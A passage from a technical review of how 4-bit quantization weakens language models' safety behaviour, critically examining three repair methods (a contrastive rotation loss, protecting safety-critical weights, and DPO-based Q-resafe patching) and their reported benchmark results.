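The two cancel out exactly at full precision but not after rounding, so choosing *T* means choosing among different rounding errors at the same bit width. If the direction of a refusal shift depends on the particular error, as in Kaya's experiment, a good choice of *T* might avoid the loss.

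Other methods choose *T* so that the quantized model's output stays close to the original's. Wee and colleagues also push it away from the base model, the version from before instruction and safety training:

loss = KL(*p*_chat ‖ *p*_quantized) − α × KL(*p*_base ‖ *p*_quantized)

The first KL divergence uses the 500 tokens that the original chat model finds most likely, and the second uses the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. α is 0.75. The calibration data is 128 passages from Wikipedia articles, so the repair uses no harmful requests or model refusals. Optimising *T* took 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant, the method the repair builds on.

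The clearest comparison comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Wee and colleagues changed only the loss.

| Build | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 7.23 | 68.25% | 62.6% |
| W4A4, squared error | 8.37 | 62.21% | 57.2% |
| W4A4, KL on all tokens | 8.28 | 62.33% | 58.0% |
| W4A4, KL on the likeliest tokens | 8.29 | 62.78% | 57.5% |
| W4A4, contrastive loss | 8.41 | 62.73% | 60.1% |

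Compared with KL on the most likely tokens, the contrastive loss recovered 2.6 of the 5.1 points lost on SafetyBench. This is evidence that 4-bit storage doesn't determine the size of the SafetyBench loss. General ability did not recover, since MMLU barely changed and remained 5.5 points below the original.

The gain is probably smaller than 2.6 points, because Wee and colleagues tried five values of α on this model and SafetyBench, and the one they chose gave the best score. The average over all five was 58.9%, which is 1.4 points above the version without the contrastive term. On the other models in their main comparison, the gain over OSTQuant was 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Qwen2-7B, both small enough to be due to chance. Average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell by 1.1 and 0.6 points in those two models, respectively.

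The Kharinaev results showed that SafetyBench is a weak measure of refusal. Wee and colleagues also plot attack success on AdvBench, which is more relevant, but only for Qwen2-7B. Their build did best among the quantized builds on that test.

Minimizing the repair's loss may not restore the original's behaviour exactly either. A full-vocabulary version of the loss, with α equal to 1, is not generally lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model, although Wee and colleagues state in an appendix that it is. Suppose the only options are refusing and complying, and the chat model complies with a probability of 10% and the base model with 70%. With α at 0.75, the loss is about 1.04 lower if the quantized model's probability of complying is 1% rather than 10%, and it keeps falling as that probability approaches zero. The loss therefore rewards refusing more often than the original does.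 In the team's tests with α = 1, perplexity rose above 69,000 with the full vocabulary, while the restricted version stayed stable. In practice *T* can only change the rounding, which limits how far the model can overshoot.

Even without a safety repair, refusal shifted in some of Kaya's builds but not in others with the same bits per weight, so bit width alone does not determine whether it shifts.

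### Protecting critical weights

Al Hakim and colleagues kept the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and quantized the rest with AWQ. They scored each weight θ as follows:

safety score(θ) = *I*_safe(θ) − β × *I*_general(θ)

*I* is a weight's average squared gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects a loss. The safety score uses 128 examples from AdvBench for safety and 128 ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset for general ability. A fairness score works the same way, using pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences and Wikipedia text. The method adds the two scores and protects the highest-ranked weights.

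Because the method subtracts general sensitivity from safety sensitivity, it can give a weight lower priority than another that matters less to safety. With β at 1, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 0.9 and a general sensitivity of 0.8 scores 0.1, while one with sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.4 and is protected first.

In the main experiments, Al Hakim and colleagues kept 60% of weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4. This averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the scales and the record of which weights are protected. An 8-bit build uses fewer bits, and their 8-bit builds were already mostly close to the originals. The results therefore can't show that safety returns at 4 bits.

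| Model and test | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafetyBench | 76.5% | 75.9% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Do-Not-Answer attack success | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HEx-PHI attack success | 9.7% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies in English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies in Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies in Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
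| Qwen2.5-7B, safe replies in Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Gemma-7B, safe replies in Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |

Al Hakim and colleagues also report that, on AlpacaEval, the protected builds follow ordinary instructions about as well as the originals and the standard AWQ builds. Taken at face value, their results show that the repair can leave a model safer than it was before quantization. With the repair, Llama's share of safe replies in Korean was 56.5 percentage points higher than with plain AWQ and 50.9 points higher than in the original.

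Restoring weights can't easily explain the Korean score of 66%. The protected build keeps 60% of the original model's weights and rounds the rest, and no step trains it to refuse. If restoring weights brings back the original's behaviour, the score should be near 15%. The remaining rounding errors could push a model towards refusal by chance, as in Kaya's builds, but those shifts were much smaller.

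A change elsewhere in the process seems more likely. With 20% of weights protected, Llama's SafetyBench accuracy was 73.8%, about two points below plain AWQ, even though that build kept more weights exact. The protected builds may therefore differ from the AWQ ones in another way, such as how they apply AWQ's scaling or format prompts. Running the same code with 100% of weights protected would test this, because the result should match the original. Testing harmless requests in Korean and Arabic would also show whether the build refuses more requests of all kinds in those languages.

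### Patching a build with more training

Unlike these two repairs, *Q-resafe* trains the quantized model. Chen and colleagues build a set of training examples with the original model's guidance, then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply to another. For a request *x*, a preferred reply *y*₊ and a rejected reply *y*₋, the standard DPO loss is

−log σ(β [log (π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)) − log (π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*))])

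π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, β is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the reference model. To avoid damaging general ability, Chen and colleagues use SNIP to identify the weights critical for safety and change only those. SNIP scores each weight by multiplying its value by its gradient.

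Before patching, the 4-bit versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat had lost little utility, scoring between 6.40 and 6.71 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for the original. Their attack success rates ranged from 16.9% to 42.4% with benign data or no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report that patching restores safety to about the original level while limiting the effect on utility. That would fit the view that these models can store safe behaviour in few bits, but that the quantization methods failed to preserve it.

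But successful patching can't show that the training recovered the behaviour that rounding had removed. DPO can train a model to refuse even if it never did before, and its loss keeps falling after the model matches the original. The original Llama-2 already gave many harmful answers under the decoding attack, so a patched model that gave almost none under that attack would be safer than the original.

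Al Hakim and colleagues tested the SNIP selection without the DPO training, keeping the selected weights of Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits. With 20% of weights protected, attack success was 3.4% on Do-Not-Answer and 9.3% on HEx-PHI. Their own selection rule gave 4.8% and 6.7%. They conclude that their rule does better overall, but SNIP had the lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer at all three protection levels they tested.

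Giving the 16-bit original the same DPO patch could help show whether the patch restores lost behavior or adds new safety training. If the original's refusals rose as much as the quantized build's, the patch would mostly be adding safety training. Comparing the patched build with the original prompt by prompt would also help, because attack success can fall to the original's level even if the patched build refuses a different set of requests. A restored build should answer the harmless requests that the original answered, and its labels should match the original's on more prompts than before the repair.
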